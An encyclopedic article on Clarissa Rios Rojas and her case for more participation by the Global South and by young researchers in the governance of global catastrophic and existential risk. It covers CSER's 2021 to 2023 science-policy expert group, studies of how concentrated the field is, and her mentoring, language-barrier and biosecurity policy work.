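# Clarissa Rios Rojas on Global South and youth participation in the governance of existential risk

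## Rios Rojas, her field and her case for wider participation

Clarissa Rios Rojas is a Peruvian molecular biologist who left laboratory research to advise governments and international organisations on science. In 2020 she joined the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, and she later became a political affairs officer at the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. She and several other researchers want people from the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Latin America, Africa, Asia and Oceania) to have a larger part in studying the worst disasters that could befall humanity and in deciding how to prepare for them. She has also worked to open science and science advice to younger researchers. She wrote most of her publications on these subjects with others, and her own statements are short.

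### Catastrophic and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would make systems humanity depends on, such as food supply, health care and government, fail worldwide. One common threshold is the death of more than 10% of the world's people, which today would mean over 800 million, far more than COVID-19 killed. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity could never recover. These are roughly the definitions Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues (2023) use in *Building a Science-Policy Interface for tackling the Global Governance*, a CSER report also available in Spanish as *Construcción de una interfaz ciencia-política para abordar la Gobernanza Global*. Usage varies. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) set no percentage, count a severe worldwide loss of well-being as catastrophic,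 and give a long-lasting global dictatorship as an example of an existential catastrophe.

The 2023 report uses a formula from disaster research in which risk equals hazard times vulnerability times exposure. The hazard is the event itself, such as an eruption or a virus, exposure is the people and things in its path, and vulnerability is how badly they would be harmed. Because the terms are multiplied, halving vulnerability halves the risk even when the hazard stays the same. Nobody can stop a supervolcano from erupting, but a government can reduce vulnerability by storing food. Rios Rojas and colleagues use food to show how vulnerability grows. Farmers once sold directly to customers at a market, but the food supply now depends on trade agreements, shipping routes and refrigerated transport, and a failure in any of these can spread to other systems.

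Fear of a man-made end to humanity goes back at least to the first nuclear weapons and the protest movements against them, but the academic field is much younger. According to Jehn and colleagues, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and a volume he edited with Milan Ćirković brought "global catastrophic risk" into use in 2008. A few institutes grew up around these ideas: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which has since closed, and CSER at Cambridge in Britain, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. The field's output rose from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and many of the most prolific authors still work at a handful of organisations.

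### From molecular biology to disarmament

Rios Rojas trained as a molecular biologist before she came to this field. According to *Studying Existential Risk in Cambridge* (2020), a profile by the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, she was born in Peru in 1984, won a scholarship to study in Turku, Finland, and stayed a second year to work in a laboratory. She then took a master's degree in Sweden, worked for a pharmaceutical company in Germany, and completed a doctorate in molecular biology in Australia in 2017. CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2020) also lists her first degree, from the Universidad Nacional Mayor de San Marcos in Peru, and three later advisory posts: at OEFA, an agency of Peru's environment ministry, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

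She told the think tank that her first step out of science was a programme for emerging leaders in Marrakesh in 2016. The birth of the first gene-edited babies in China in 2018 prompted her to look for a place that combined science with policy advice. She found it at CSER, which she joined in March 2020 as the pandemic was closing borders. She described her job there as being "the bridge between research and policy makers". By then she had also founded Ekpa'palek, which offers Latin American students free mentoring. In the same portrait, she came close to giving a personal motive when she called empathy a quality "worryingly lacking in many well-educated people", who in her view care little about the rest of the world. She did not yet turn this complaint into a proposal about who should do the research.

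She now works at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, where she helps governments carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. This is according to undated profiles by the Global Young Academy, an international academy of about 200 early- and mid-career scientists, by the Policy Center for the New South (*Clarissa Rios Rojas*) and by the World Science Forum (*Dr Clarissa Rios Rojas*). None gives the date of her appointment, but the February 2023 report still lists her under CSER, so she probably moved after that.

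### The argument in steps

In May 2021 Rios Rojas addressed the UN's forum on science and technology as a CSER researcher and a member of the Global Young Academy. She presented four points as outcomes of CSER's research, so the content is partly the centre's.

She first recommended that governments set up formal, worldwide ways of monitoring how emerging technologies affect biodiversity, including any unintended harm. She also encouraged all nations to create offices that use foresight, the structured study of possible futures, to understand and manage future risks from technology. She argued that because global injustice and inequality drive extreme risk, assessments of technological threats need to include the social sciences. Finally, she offered governments scientists' help in writing policy.

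The demand to bring researchers from the Global South into the field appears in the 2023 report, but Rios Rojas did not ask this of the forum. The case for it has to be pieced together from the UN statement and two co-written reports, so the order of the argument below is a reconstruction.

1. *Injustice and inequality raise extreme risk.* Rios Rojas told the UN forum that they worsen particular hazards, such as climate change and global conflict, and also leave societies more vulnerable and hamper efforts to respond. Rios Rojas and colleagues list extreme poverty, inequality and distrust of government among the sources of vulnerability.
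2. *Natural science and engineering cannot assess such risks alone.* She made the point about the social sciences in the UN statement. Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, in *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a CSER guide for researchers, add the humanities.
3. *Every country needs its own capacity to look ahead.* This rests on the UN statement, where she recommended foresight offices for all nations.
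4. *Research becomes good policy when researchers and policymakers develop it together.* The *Pathways* guide advises researchers to involve policymakers from the design of a project onwards. The 2023 report adds that recommendations should go through trials in particular countries, regions or institutions before anyone adopts them.
5. *Most academic research on catastrophic risk has come from the United States and Britain.* Rios Rojas and colleagues state this in the 2023 report, in a list of weaknesses in the field during the pandemic.

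Rios Rojas argues that people from the Global South should help study and govern these risks. She and her ten co-authors made this one of six aims for the international expert group whose work the 2023 report describes. CSER's summary of the report lists amplifying views from the Global South among the group's achievements.

The premises do not fully support that conclusion. A sociologist in London can study how poverty would make a pandemic worse in Lima, and a foresight office in Lima can work from papers written in Cambridge. These arrangements would meet the demand for social science and national foresight without changing who belongs to the field. The fourth premise gives more support, since a trial in a particular country needs partners there, but those partners may test a recommendation without having had any say in writing it.

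Two further claims could close the gap. The first is that people who live with a vulnerability notice things about it that outsiders miss. Comparing the hazards and remedies that differently composed groups propose could help test this. The second is that people who would suffer in a catastrophe are entitled to a say in how the world prepares for it, even if their participation doesn't change the findings. Rios Rojas and colleagues lean towards the first claim when they credit the mix of regions and professions in the expert group with giving it different perspectives on global risk. A panel on linking science and policy in this field, which the Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge reported on, came closer to the second. It stressed the role of the Global South and agreed that civil society must take a direct part in shaping research, though this was the panel's shared view and can't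 be credited to Rios Rojas alone.

Cost is a separate difficulty. A foresight office competes with clinics and schools for money and trained staff, and the competition is hardest in the countries that have least of both. The 2023 report partly acknowledges this, saying that governments often treat planning for such risks as desirable but less urgent than their immediate problems, and that attention to catastrophic risks creates a conflict of priorities. It argues that some catastrophes would come too fast for any reaction to suffice, so prevention is worth paying for in advance. That is a good reason for someone to pay, but it does not settle whether a poor country should run its own office or share one with its neighbours, a question the UN statement does not address.

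Youth gets less attention in these documents. Rios Rojas and colleagues describe the expert group as committed to working across generations, but do not explain there what younger members would add. She makes her case for young researchers mainly in other work.

### Where artificial intelligence comes in

Rios Rojas discusses AI as one hazard among several, and its treatment has varied with the occasion. In the think tank's portrait of June 2020, she listed the dangers CSER studied as engineered pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, biological threats and climate change, and did not mention AI. In the UN statement a year later, she spoke of "the misuse of emerging technologies" without naming any. UNDRR's *Building a science-policy interface to tackle the global governance*, which announced a talk she gave at a UN conference on disaster risk, gives "misaligned AI" as its first example, meaning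 AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, followed by nuclear winter, supervolcanoes and extreme climate change. In the 2023 report, Rios Rojas and colleagues write of the misuse of AI, or catastrophic accidents with AI that governments regulate badly, alongside biological and nuclear weapons.

These are different problems. Misuse calls for controls on who can access a system, weak regulation is a failing of governments, and misalignment is at least partly an engineering problem inside the companies that build AI. She does not rank them in these documents. In a first-person profile for CSER, she again paired the misuse of AI with bioweapons and wrote that she hoped to work for an organisation concerned with AI strategy, policy and ethics. Her UN post dealt with biological weapons instead, though the Policy Center for the New South says her current work includes AI-enabled biology.

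Her field gives AI more weight than she does. Jehn and colleagues found that the literature strongly emphasizes AI, with climate change a close second, while the two examples she gave the UN forum were climate change and conflict. The difference matters for her first premise, because the link between inequality and risk is easier to trace for some hazards than for others. Poverty plainly affects who survives a failed harvest, but it would matter much less if an AI system escaped human control and threatened everyone at once. For AI, the case for wider participation would have to rest more on who writes the rules and whose interests they protect.

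### How concentrated the field is

The claim that most of the research comes from two countries is the easiest part of the argument to check, but the 2023 report gives no figure for it. Jehn and colleagues published the first systematic count in the journal *Earth System Dynamics* on 22 July 2025.

On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, abstract or, where available, full text. The search returned 3,437 documents. They used software to sort these into clusters by how far their reference lists overlapped, on the principle that works citing the same sources belong to the same discussion. Documents with almost no connection to the rest dropped out. After reading titles and abstracts, they also discarded clusters that used the terms in another sense, such as the danger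 an illness poses to a patient. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters, including AI, climate change, pandemics and governance.

Authors in the United States and Britain contributed around 60% of the publications. Germany, Australia and Canada also contributed substantially. The vast majority of authors were in OECD countries, which are mostly rich. The team estimated gender using a program that guesses it from first names. The program can be wrong about individuals, but the team judged it adequate for totals. About 75% of the authors were men. The share reached about 85% in the cluster on food security and resilience, and only the pandemic and biotechnology clusters came close to parity. None of the ten most prolific authors was a woman.

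So the 2023 report was right in the ordinary sense of "most". The pattern may also sustain itself. Jehn and colleagues write that because the work is concentrated at a few organisations, many researchers who live outside the United States and Britain find it difficult to start. They recommend making geographic and gender diversity a higher priority. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) had already called for a more diverse field. Three of the Jehn study's nine authors worked at CSER and most of the others had some stake in the field, so this is a community examining itself. However, they have published their data and code, so anyone can repeat the work.

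Their search probably misses papers written wholly in Spanish or Portuguese, because both search terms are English. They say that the literature relevant to these risks is much larger than the literature that uses the two phrases. A Peruvian study of crop failure or an Indonesian study of volcanoes may bear directly on a global catastrophe without using either phrase. The figures therefore show who uses the field's own terms, and they may understate how much researchers in the Global South already know about the hazards. If so, part of the task would be to find and read existing work as well as to recruit new people.

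The geographic figures are also approximate. The OECD includes Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica, so a low count outside it doesn't necessarily mean a low count for the Global South. The country figures are based on the institutions where authors work, not where they come from, so a paper that Rios Rojas wrote at Cambridge would add to the British share.

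## The international expert group on catastrophic risk, 2021 to 2023

Rios Rojas's largest project in this field was an international expert group that CSER ran from 2021 to 2023. She brought in its co-organiser, presented it at a UN conference and was first author of its final report. The group was a science-policy interface, a standing arrangement through which researchers and policymakers exchange knowledge and develop research and policy together. Rios Rojas and colleagues gave two main reasons for setting up such an interface. The governance of catastrophic risk is fragmented, because separate treaties deal with nuclear weapons, biological weapons and other single hazards. Officials also rarely look for research on such risks, because the subject is not on their agendas.

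The group aimed to spread awareness of catastrophic risks outside universities, build trust between academics and policy staff, produce research connected to policy, produce policy based on evidence, support global governance, and bring voices from the Global South into the discussion.

### How CSER set it up

The Templeton Foundation funded the work from March 2020 to February 2023 through a CSER programme called A Science of Global Risk. CSER spent most of the first year making contacts. Between February and April 2021 it consulted 20 people in what it called a scoping exercise. It asked them what needed to change in the governance of catastrophic risk, what a first workshop should produce and whom to invite.

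Those 20 people had an early say in what the group would be. Rios Rojas and colleagues list nine of them under Europe, three each under North America and Oceania, two each under South America and Asia, and one under Africa. Six worked at CSER. The only governments or parliaments on the list were Britain's and Finland's. People from the Global South therefore had a small part in planning a group that was meant to bring in their views.

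CSER then looked for academics who knew how policy is made and for "policy brokers", people in international bodies and similar organisations who carry research to decision-makers. Among academics, it invited some specialists in neighbouring subjects such as risk communication and financial risk, but concentrated on experts who already worked on catastrophic risk and policy. That focus favoured the United States and Britain, where most of the field's researchers work. CSER's list of desired policy expertise included Latin American policy, European policy and disaster preparedness in Asia, but nothing specific to Africa.

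In mid-2021, as the group was forming, Rios Rojas published the *Pathways* guide with Catherine Richards and Catherine Rhodes. They interviewed six CSER researchers and one science-policy broker, and wrote six case studies from the interviews on how academics had influenced policy. Four concerned work with the British parliament or government: evidence to the House of Lords on AI, a bill on future generations, a parliamentary group on the same subject, and advice to the Cabinet Office. The other two concerned foresight for an intergovernmental organisation and negotiations on the Biological Weapons Convention. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk* (Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the guide, adds that the future generations bill passed the Lords but ran out of time before the Commons could pass it.

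Some of the guide's advice would work anywhere, such as preferring one committed advocate in a parliament to many lukewarm ones, but its procedures would not work in every political system. According to the Centre for Science and Policy, Ernesto Fernandez Polcuch, the head of UNESCO in Peru, pointed out at the guide's launch that Latin America's presidential systems differ from Western Europe's parliamentary ones, which makes it harder to bring scientific evidence into policy in Latin America. The expert group was a chance to collect experience from other political systems.

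### Who the 31 members were

The group had 31 members. Rios Rojas and colleagues list 11 under Europe, five under North America, five under South America, four under Asia, three under Oceania, and one each under Central America, Africa and the Middle East. Eighteen worked in policy and 13 in academia. Thirteen were women, a much larger share than among the field's authors.

The regional labels do not always show where a member worked. Rios Rojas, who worked at Cambridge, and Ángela Aristizábal, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, both count as South American. Shahar Avin, who worked at CSER like Rios Rojas, appears under the Middle East. One academic had moved from the National University of Singapore to the University of Amsterdam by the second workshop, but the list of participants still places her under Asia.

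A count by employer looks like this:

| Employer | Members |
|---|---|
| Bodies with a worldwide remit, such as UN offices and the International Science Council | 8 |
| British universities (five at CSER, one at Oxford) | 6 |
| Regional bodies for Latin America, the Caribbean or Asia | 4 |
| European regional bodies | 3 |
| Universities in Brazil, Jamaica and South Africa | 3 |
| Organisations in the United States | 2 |
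| Universities in New Zealand | 2 |
| Universities in Japan and Singapore | 2 |
| Independent | 1 |

By region, 11 members come under South America, Central America, Africa or Asia. Seven worked for institutions in the Global South or for regional bodies that serve it, but only if the Inter-American Development Bank is counted, which has its headquarters in Washington. Three members worked at universities in the Global South, all of them in middle-income countries. Nobody on the list worked for a national government. The only member from Africa was Kristel Fourie of North-West University in South Africa.

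Which count is better depends on what the group wanted from its members. If the aim was to hear from people who know the Global South, Rios Rojas's label is fair, since she still knew Peru after she moved to Cambridge. Membership also gives a university in Jamaica or a disaster centre in Asia contacts and a place in later projects, and for that purpose the employer matters more.

Even the lower count, seven of the 31 members or about 23%, is high compared with the field. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, searched English-language publications and found that 3.4% came from South America, 3.6% from South and Southeast Asia and 1.1% from Africa. The comparison is only rough, because one figure counts people and the others count papers.

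### The online meetings and the survey

The members first met at a two-day online workshop in October 2021. Rios Rojas had asked the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva organisation that connects researchers on existential risk with the UN, to help design and run it. In a review of its own first year, the Simon Institute reported around 30 participants, about half of them researchers and half people who worked on risk in international organisations.

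The group agreed on a mission to build a network that would use scientific evidence and diplomacy to support global governance. It then ranked ten priorities for change, none of which mentions the Global South. For research, the group wanted an agenda built around questions that matter to policy, more skill in dealing with policymakers, training in writing for them, and guides to major treaties. For policy, it wanted training for officials through workshops and games, a map of who governs which risks, a checklist for influencing policy, an exchange of lessons, plainer messages, and a list of policy ideas.

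The Simon Institute reported that the workshop improved relations between researchers and officials, and that the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council said afterwards that they wanted to understand catastrophic risks better. The institute was not a neutral source, because it had co-organised the event, its two leaders belonged to the group, and its review included an appeal for about $4 million.

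CSER held five monthly meetings from January to May 2022. The first was about guides for scientists who want to work with the British parliament or the Biological Weapons Convention. The later meetings covered examples of similar groups around the world, a database of policy recommendations, advice on a scientific advisory body for the convention, and *Our Common Agenda*, the UN Secretary-General's 2021 plan for reforming international cooperation.

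The best-attended meeting, on the UN's planned Summit of the Future, began at 2 p.m. British time. The worst-attended one, on good practice in policy, began at 9 a.m., which in winter is 4 a.m. in Jamaica and 6 a.m. in southern Brazil. An afternoon start suits the Americas and Africa but falls late in the evening in Tokyo and around midnight or later in New Zealand. In a survey, members gave time zones as one reason for absence, along with overwork, travel and other commitments. Start times can't explain the whole difference in attendance, because the UN summit was probably also the more popular subject.

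CSER sent out that survey in July 2022 and received 20 replies. CSER asked members whether they had learned more about catastrophic risk, met or worked with one another outside the meetings, and widened their professional networks, and whether the group was succeeding in developing policy and research jointly. None of the questions was about the Global South, and Rios Rojas and colleagues do not break the answers down by region. The survey therefore cannot show whether a member in South Africa benefited as much from the group as one in Geneva, or changed anyone's mind. The eleven members who did not reply may well have been less involved.

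Rios Rojas also tried to recruit more widely by presenting the group on 25 May 2022 at the UN's Global Platform for Disaster Risk Reduction, a large conference held that year in Bali. CSER's *Clarissa Rios Rojas presented at the UN Global Platform* (2022) describes the talk as "a direct invitation to participants" to join. This was more open than choosing members from Cambridge, and the audience included professional disaster managers. The talk does not seem to have brought in new members, since all 15 who came to the group's next workshop were among the original 31.

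### The Cambridge workshop and its two proposals

The second workshop was held in Cambridge over two days in October 2022. Fifteen members and five guests attended, and seven of the 20 had a CSER affiliation. Four worked for institutions in the Global South or for offices serving it: Fourie, Aslam Perwaiz of the Asian Disaster Preparedness Center, Marcos Regis da Silva of the Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research, and Mayleen Cabral of UNDRR's office for the Americas and the Caribbean. The members from universities in Brazil and Jamaica did not attend.

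On the first day members presented work in progress and the others commented on it. Three of the nine sessions had a regional subject. One presented African perspectives on disaster and participation, and another covered fragmented environmental governance and research funding in the Americas. In the third, participants discussed how to bring more technical expertise to the Asian Disaster Preparedness Center, and so to the Global South. The other six covered subjects including the UN, green bonds, the auditing of AI systems and refuges to protect people in a global catastrophe.

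On the second day, participants drafted policy recommendations. They defined a problem, described how institutions handle it now, proposed one to three improvements, listed the obstacles, and named the organisations and events through which a proposal might succeed. They then discussed how well the recommendations and these routes suited conditions in the Global South. The drawback of holding this discussion last is that participants had already chosen the problem by the time they could find that a proposal would fail in Kingston or Nairobi. Fourie, Perwaiz and Regis da Silva could also have influenced the earlier drafting, however.

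Rios Rojas and colleagues single out two ideas from that day. One was to have practitioners from the Global South write educational material on catastrophic risk for training public officials. The other was to create the post of Chief Risk Officer in the office of the UN Secretary-General.

The published draft of the second proposal starts from the premise that institutions within and between countries lack the capacity to manage such complex risks. The proposed officer would devote 80% of the effort to preventing catastrophes and 20% to mitigating them, run an alarm system that tracks how the risks develop, and ensure that UN work on climate, disasters and education takes these risks into account. To establish the role, supporters would write a one-page case with academic backing, find governments willing to champion it (the draft suggests Finland, South Korea, South Africa and Canada),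 seek money from philanthropists or the UN Foundation, and take the idea to the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism.

The idea had already appeared in Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* in June 2021, a response to a report on extreme risks from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Sophie Dannreuther of that centre had taken part in CSER's scoping exercise a few months earlier. The workshop developed the idea into a proposal for a UN post with a rank and a division of labour.

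The Chief Risk Officer's proposed rank is a weakness. The draft places the post at D-1 or D-2, the UN's two director grades, which are below the assistant secretaries-general and under-secretaries-general who run many of its departments. A director could warn and coordinate, but would have little power over the agencies whose priorities needed to change. A post in New York would also do little about the first half of the problem, the lack of capacity within countries. The training material would have addressed that more directly, and it was the only one of the two ideas in which people from the Global South would do the writing. The 2023 report gives it one line and the Chief Risk Officer a full page.

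### What happened after February 2023

Rios Rojas and colleagues published their report on 20 February 2023, the month the group's funding ended, and asked in it for other organisations and donors to sponsor a continuation. The group seems to have ended then. CSER's *A Science Policy Interface for GCR* dates the work from January 2021 to February 2023 and offers the method as a tool for building similar groups. By May 2025, former member Lalitha Sundaram and her CSER colleague Lara Mani were writing about the network in the past tense.

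CSER's account of the tool mentions neither the training material nor the Chief Risk Officer, and there is no sign that the UN created the post. Rios Rojas's CSER profile lists the High-Level Advisory Board among the bodies she has worked with, so she may have had a way to deliver the proposal, but she does not say that she did.

The UN has since taken up part of the officer's job in another form by publishing its first global risk report, written under the guidance of the Secretary-General's executive office. According to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, the report is based on a survey that asked more than 1,100 people in 136 countries which risks matter most and which ones international institutions are least ready for. The idea didn't come from the group, since the Secretary-General had announced such a report in *Our Common Agenda* in September 2021, more than a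 year before the Cambridge workshop. Members did discuss how to support it in May 2022. The survey reached far more countries than the group did, but people who answer a questionnaire have less influence than those who help to write it.

The group's clearest legacy is probably a UNDRR briefing of September 2023, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023). UNDRR produced it with the International Science Council, the Simon Institute and CSER, all of which had staff in the group. The briefing reviewed a UN catalogue of 302 hazards and identified ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe, including deadly pandemics and nuclear winter. It listed climate change and AI separately, as processes that can create or worsen other hazards. The Simon Institute's account suggests that the October 2021 workshop helped prompt interest in these hazards. But UNDRR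 and the International Science Council also included existential risk in a joint research framework in 2021, so they might have pursued the subject anyway.

### Did it amplify views from the Global South?

CSER says that the group was able to "amplify the views from the Global South" on managing catastrophic risk. This is the organisers' own assessment, made while they were seeking new funding, and they did not say how they had measured it. Good evidence would be a recommendation that changed because of something a member from Jamaica or South Africa said, or an idea from the Global South that reached a UN text.

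Rios Rojas and colleagues give no such example. Their report lists the titles of the sessions on Africa and the Americas but not what the speakers argued, so readers don't find out what the African perspectives on disaster are. Publishing the talks would have taken little effort and would itself have amplified them.

The report's list of authors is better evidence. Fourie, Cabral and Jake Okechukwu Effoduh, whom CSER had consulted in 2021 and listed under Africa, are among its 11 authors, as is Rios Rojas. Authors can usually object to a text before it is published, which gives them more power than people who only attend a meeting. The group also brought Perwaiz and Regis da Silva, who work for regional organisations with their own links to governments, together with UN staff. Such contacts can produce results years later, which a 2023 report could not record.

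However, influence in this field seems to come through personal contacts. The Simon Institute attributes the inclusion of the term "existential risk" in *Our Common Agenda* to the contacts that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and staff of CSER and the Future of Life Institute had in the Secretary-General's office. The text came out in September 2021, before the expert group held its first workshop. A network can eventually give its members from the Global South such contacts, but two years of mostly online meetings is a short time to build them.

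The UNDRR briefing, the most substantial document to follow from the group's work, shows a similar imbalance. All seven of its authors worked in Switzerland, France or Britain, and three had belonged to the group. Stauffer and colleagues consulted people from the Global South. They thank four other group members for their advice, including Barbara Carby of the University of the West Indies and Aristizábal, and they drew on 254 survey responses from experts in many regions.

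## Her work for young and early-career researchers

"Youth participation" can refer to three groups. Young people in general include school pupils, students and anyone else governments count as youth. Early-career researchers are a much smaller and highly educated group. *Mitigating losses* (López-Vergès, Urbani and colleagues, 2021), which Rios Rojas co-wrote, defines them as doctoral students, postdoctoral fellows and scientists with up to ten years' experience after the doctorate, with some flexibility. Future generations are people not yet born, who can't take part and depend on the living to speak for them.

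These groups need different things. A youth council may suit a 17-year-old, but a 38-year-old postdoctoral researcher in Accra probably needs a grant and a longer contract. People not yet born need laws or officials that take their interests into account. The labels are also used loosely. The median age of Global Young Academy members is about 40. OWSD, an organisation for women scientists from developing countries, lists Rios Rojas as a UNESCO youth delegate in January 2017, when she was at least 32.

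Most of her work here concerns early-career researchers and students who hope to enter a profession. Her main contribution for future generations was advising the British parliament on the future generations bill, a role listed by the World Science Forum. Her work concerning young people in general consists mostly of talks in schools and a short passage on science education.

### Ekpa'palek

Rios Rojas founded Ekpa'palek in December 2015, while she was finishing her doctorate in Australia. The name means helping a person to walk in Shiwilu, an indigenous language of the Peruvian jungle. *My journey* (Rios Rojas, 2022), which she apparently wrote in 2016, describes how she grew up in a low-income family and paid her living costs at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden by cleaning ships and houses, collecting glasses, teaching Spanish and babysitting. She started Ekpa'palek because she thought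 millions of girls and boys in Peru faced the same lack of money and opportunity and had not been able to overcome it.

The organisation began with three free programmes. One found hosts to house students during internships abroad. Another matched students with experienced professionals, who mentored them over Skype. The third sent professional women into secondary schools and other institutions to give girls new role models. By 2018, when Rios Rojas spoke to the network 500 Women Scientists for *Fitting into the Bigger Picture*, the three programmes were mentoring, women's empowerment and work with indigenous communities, and the team had grown to more than 50 professionals. In World Pulse's *A project for women empowerment in Latin America* (2019), she describes workshops on sexual health, on recognising and reporting gender violence, and on starting a small business with ornamental plants.

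Ekpa'palek offers mentoring in Spanish, Quechua, English and Portuguese, and has helped more than 400 students and professionals, according to a World Economic Forum profile from her Cambridge years. That is roughly 100 people a year at most, a respectable number for a small nonprofit. But "helped" could mean one conversation or a year of regular advice, and the profile includes no comparison with similar students who had no mentor. People who apply for mentoring are already more determined than most, and might have won scholarships without it.

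The programmes also support careers in general. Rios Rojas told 500 Women Scientists that their purpose was to help Latin American students and so promote their countries' social and economic development. She linked the programmes to the UN's goals on education, gender equality and inequality. None of them trains people to study pandemics, AI or any other catastrophic risk. Ekpa'palek can contribute to the study of such risks only indirectly, by helping a few people stay in science or public service who would otherwise have dropped out.

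The original hosting programme could have harmed the Global South by drawing researchers away. Time abroad can lead to a job abroad, as it did for Rios Rojas in Finland. When a Peruvian researcher stays in Europe, Peru's universities and ministries have one fewer person to call on. Online mentoring carries less of this risk because students can stay in their own country.

### The Global Young Academy

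The Global Young Academy works with people much further into their careers. It selects members for five-year terms based on the quality of their research and their commitment to service. *Challenges faced by ECRs in LAC* (López Vergès, 2021), a presentation on early-career researchers in Latin America and the Caribbean, reports that by 2021 the academy had 258 alumni and a network covering 83 countries.

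By June 2020 Rios Rojas was co-leading the academy's working group on science advice, though the World Economic Forum calls her the group's lead. She also led workshops on advising governments, which the World Science Forum links to the academy and to the International Network for Government Science Advice. This work is closer to her argument about catastrophic risk than Ekpa'palek is, because it prepares scientists to deal with policymakers. Her biographies do not record what advice the group gave or whether any government acted on it.

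Her best-documented work for the academy concerns do-it-yourself biology, experiments that people do in community laboratories, garages and kitchens instead of universities or companies. The academy had a working group on the subject until June 2021. Global Young Academy's *DIY Biology* describes the group's special focus on young people and argues that governments should take advice from a new generation of experts, some with little formal training. Rios Rojas helped organise a panel on the movement in Latin America in 2018 and a session on its ethics at the World Science Forum in Budapest in 2019.

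She then co-wrote *Submission of Evidence for the UK's Biological Security Strategy* with seven other people, and CSER published it in May 2022. Four of the eight authors worked in the Global South, three in Malaysia and one in Panama, and the first author was the working group's research assistant.

In *Empowering Do-it-yourself Biology by Doing-it-together*, Zulkefli, Tan and colleagues count more than 160 active do-it-yourself biology groups worldwide. They credit amateurs with helping to design cheap laboratory equipment, which matters most in developing countries, and with producing tests and protective equipment during the pandemic. They also report that dangerous bacteria contaminated some home gene-editing kits and that a few people injected themselves with COVID-19 vaccines they had designed, and they warn that openly published genetic information could help someone make a weapon.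 Only Germany and Australia had taken specific steps to regulate do-it-yourself biology. Germany punishes genetic engineering outside certified premises with fines of up to €50,000 or up to three years in prison, while Australia requires a licence for work with certain modified organisms.

They made three recommendations:

- Governments should agree on an international framework that makes do-it-yourself biologists accountable.
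- Each country should license them after training in biosafety, ethics and risk assessment, and keep an up-to-date register of people and projects.
- The community should reform its own rules around an international code of conduct that allows for differences between countries, with legislation to back it up.

None of the recommendations is specifically about young scientists or scientists from the Global South. Zulkefli and colleagues come closest to addressing young scientists when they praise a programme in which high-school students use DNA to identify the fish in sushi, and iGEM, an international competition in which students engineer organisms. They argue that such experience helps to secure a future generation of scientists, but the passage doesn't explain what young people could contribute to policy now.

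Licensing could also make entry harder for the people the working group hoped to attract. A student at a community laboratory in Lima may have no biosafety course nearby and no money to travel to one. Training is still a reasonable condition for work that could hurt other people, so the sensible answer is probably to subsidise it, though the submission does not discuss who would pay.

Rios Rojas sent a second submission to the same strategy with Silviu Petrovan and William Sutherland, two colleagues from a Cambridge biosecurity initiative. *Synthetic Biology Policy Recommendations* recommends that synthetic organisms carry safeguards such as "kill switches", that governments plan for accidental releases, and that everyone the technology might affect take part early in decisions about its use. That last principle would cover young people and farmers in poor countries, but the submission does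 not single out either group.

### Language and the pandemic

In 2021, Rios Rojas co-wrote two papers on barriers that keep researchers out. In *Ten tips for overcoming language barriers in science*, Amano, Rios Rojas and colleagues (2021) argue that the dominance of English puts under-represented communities at a disadvantage, hides knowledge published in other languages, and makes it harder for decision-makers to use science. Rios Rojas had already addressed the language barrier in a 2018 *Nature* article, "Students need guidance in languages they speak".

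Some of the ten tips are for individual researchers, who should publish summaries in several languages, search for literature beyond English and help translate new technical terms. The tip about searching is relevant to the study of catastrophic risk, where the main count of publications relied on English search terms. Other tips are for institutions. Journals should judge the science separately from the fluency of the writing, and universities should credit translations when they assess staff.

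The seventh tip is the most relevant to participation. The University of Queensland's *Overcoming language barriers in science* (2021) recommends considering language background when choosing conference speakers, journal editors and new employees. The authors warn that a diverse group is often not enough, because people still tend to listen more to native English speakers, and suggest measures such as interpretation. So a panel that debates quickly in English may hear little from a Bolivian member.

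The paper is a commentary with a practical checklist, and it does not test whether the tips work. Later research supports its account of the problem. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, a survey study by Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda, Berdejo-Espinola and others that Rios Rojas did not co-author, found that non-native speakers put more effort than native speakers into reading, writing and presenting, especially early in their careers. Some also avoided conferences or declined to give talks because of language barriers. *Bioinformatics in Español*, an article about Spanish-language student groups, cites surveys in Latin America in which a third of young biologists turned down international conferences because they would have had to present in English.

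In the pandemic paper, published in November 2021, López-Vergès and 23 co-authors argue that COVID-19 drew money and attention to the fields that could help fight it, while closed laboratories and borders delayed much other research. Early-career researchers had less protection than senior colleagues because many were on temporary contracts and needed results to win their next grant. The authors expected the damage to be worse in countries with weaker research systems, which often send young scientists abroad for part of their training. They also thought women with children would fall behind.

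Online meetings partly made up for this. The Global Young Academy's virtual general meetings in 2020 and 2021 had some of its highest attendance rates, and an online gathering in September 2020 brought together 70 representatives of more than 40 young academies. Participants no longer needed visas or money for travel, but poor internet connections kept people away, so the paper recommends paying for participants' internet access. It also calls for mentoring, longer grant deadlines, cheaper conferences and fellowships that let young researchers start new collaborations.

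This paper is also a commentary. It draws on published studies and the academy's own experience and contains no new survey, so it cannot show how many careers the pandemic ended or how much a given measure would help. Its authors wrote on behalf of a group they belonged to, which gave them first-hand knowledge but also a reason to ask for more support. Better evidence from Latin America was scarce at the time. López Vergès's presentation includes the academy's review of 101 articles on the region's early-career researchers, which found that the literature did not cover their actual experience.

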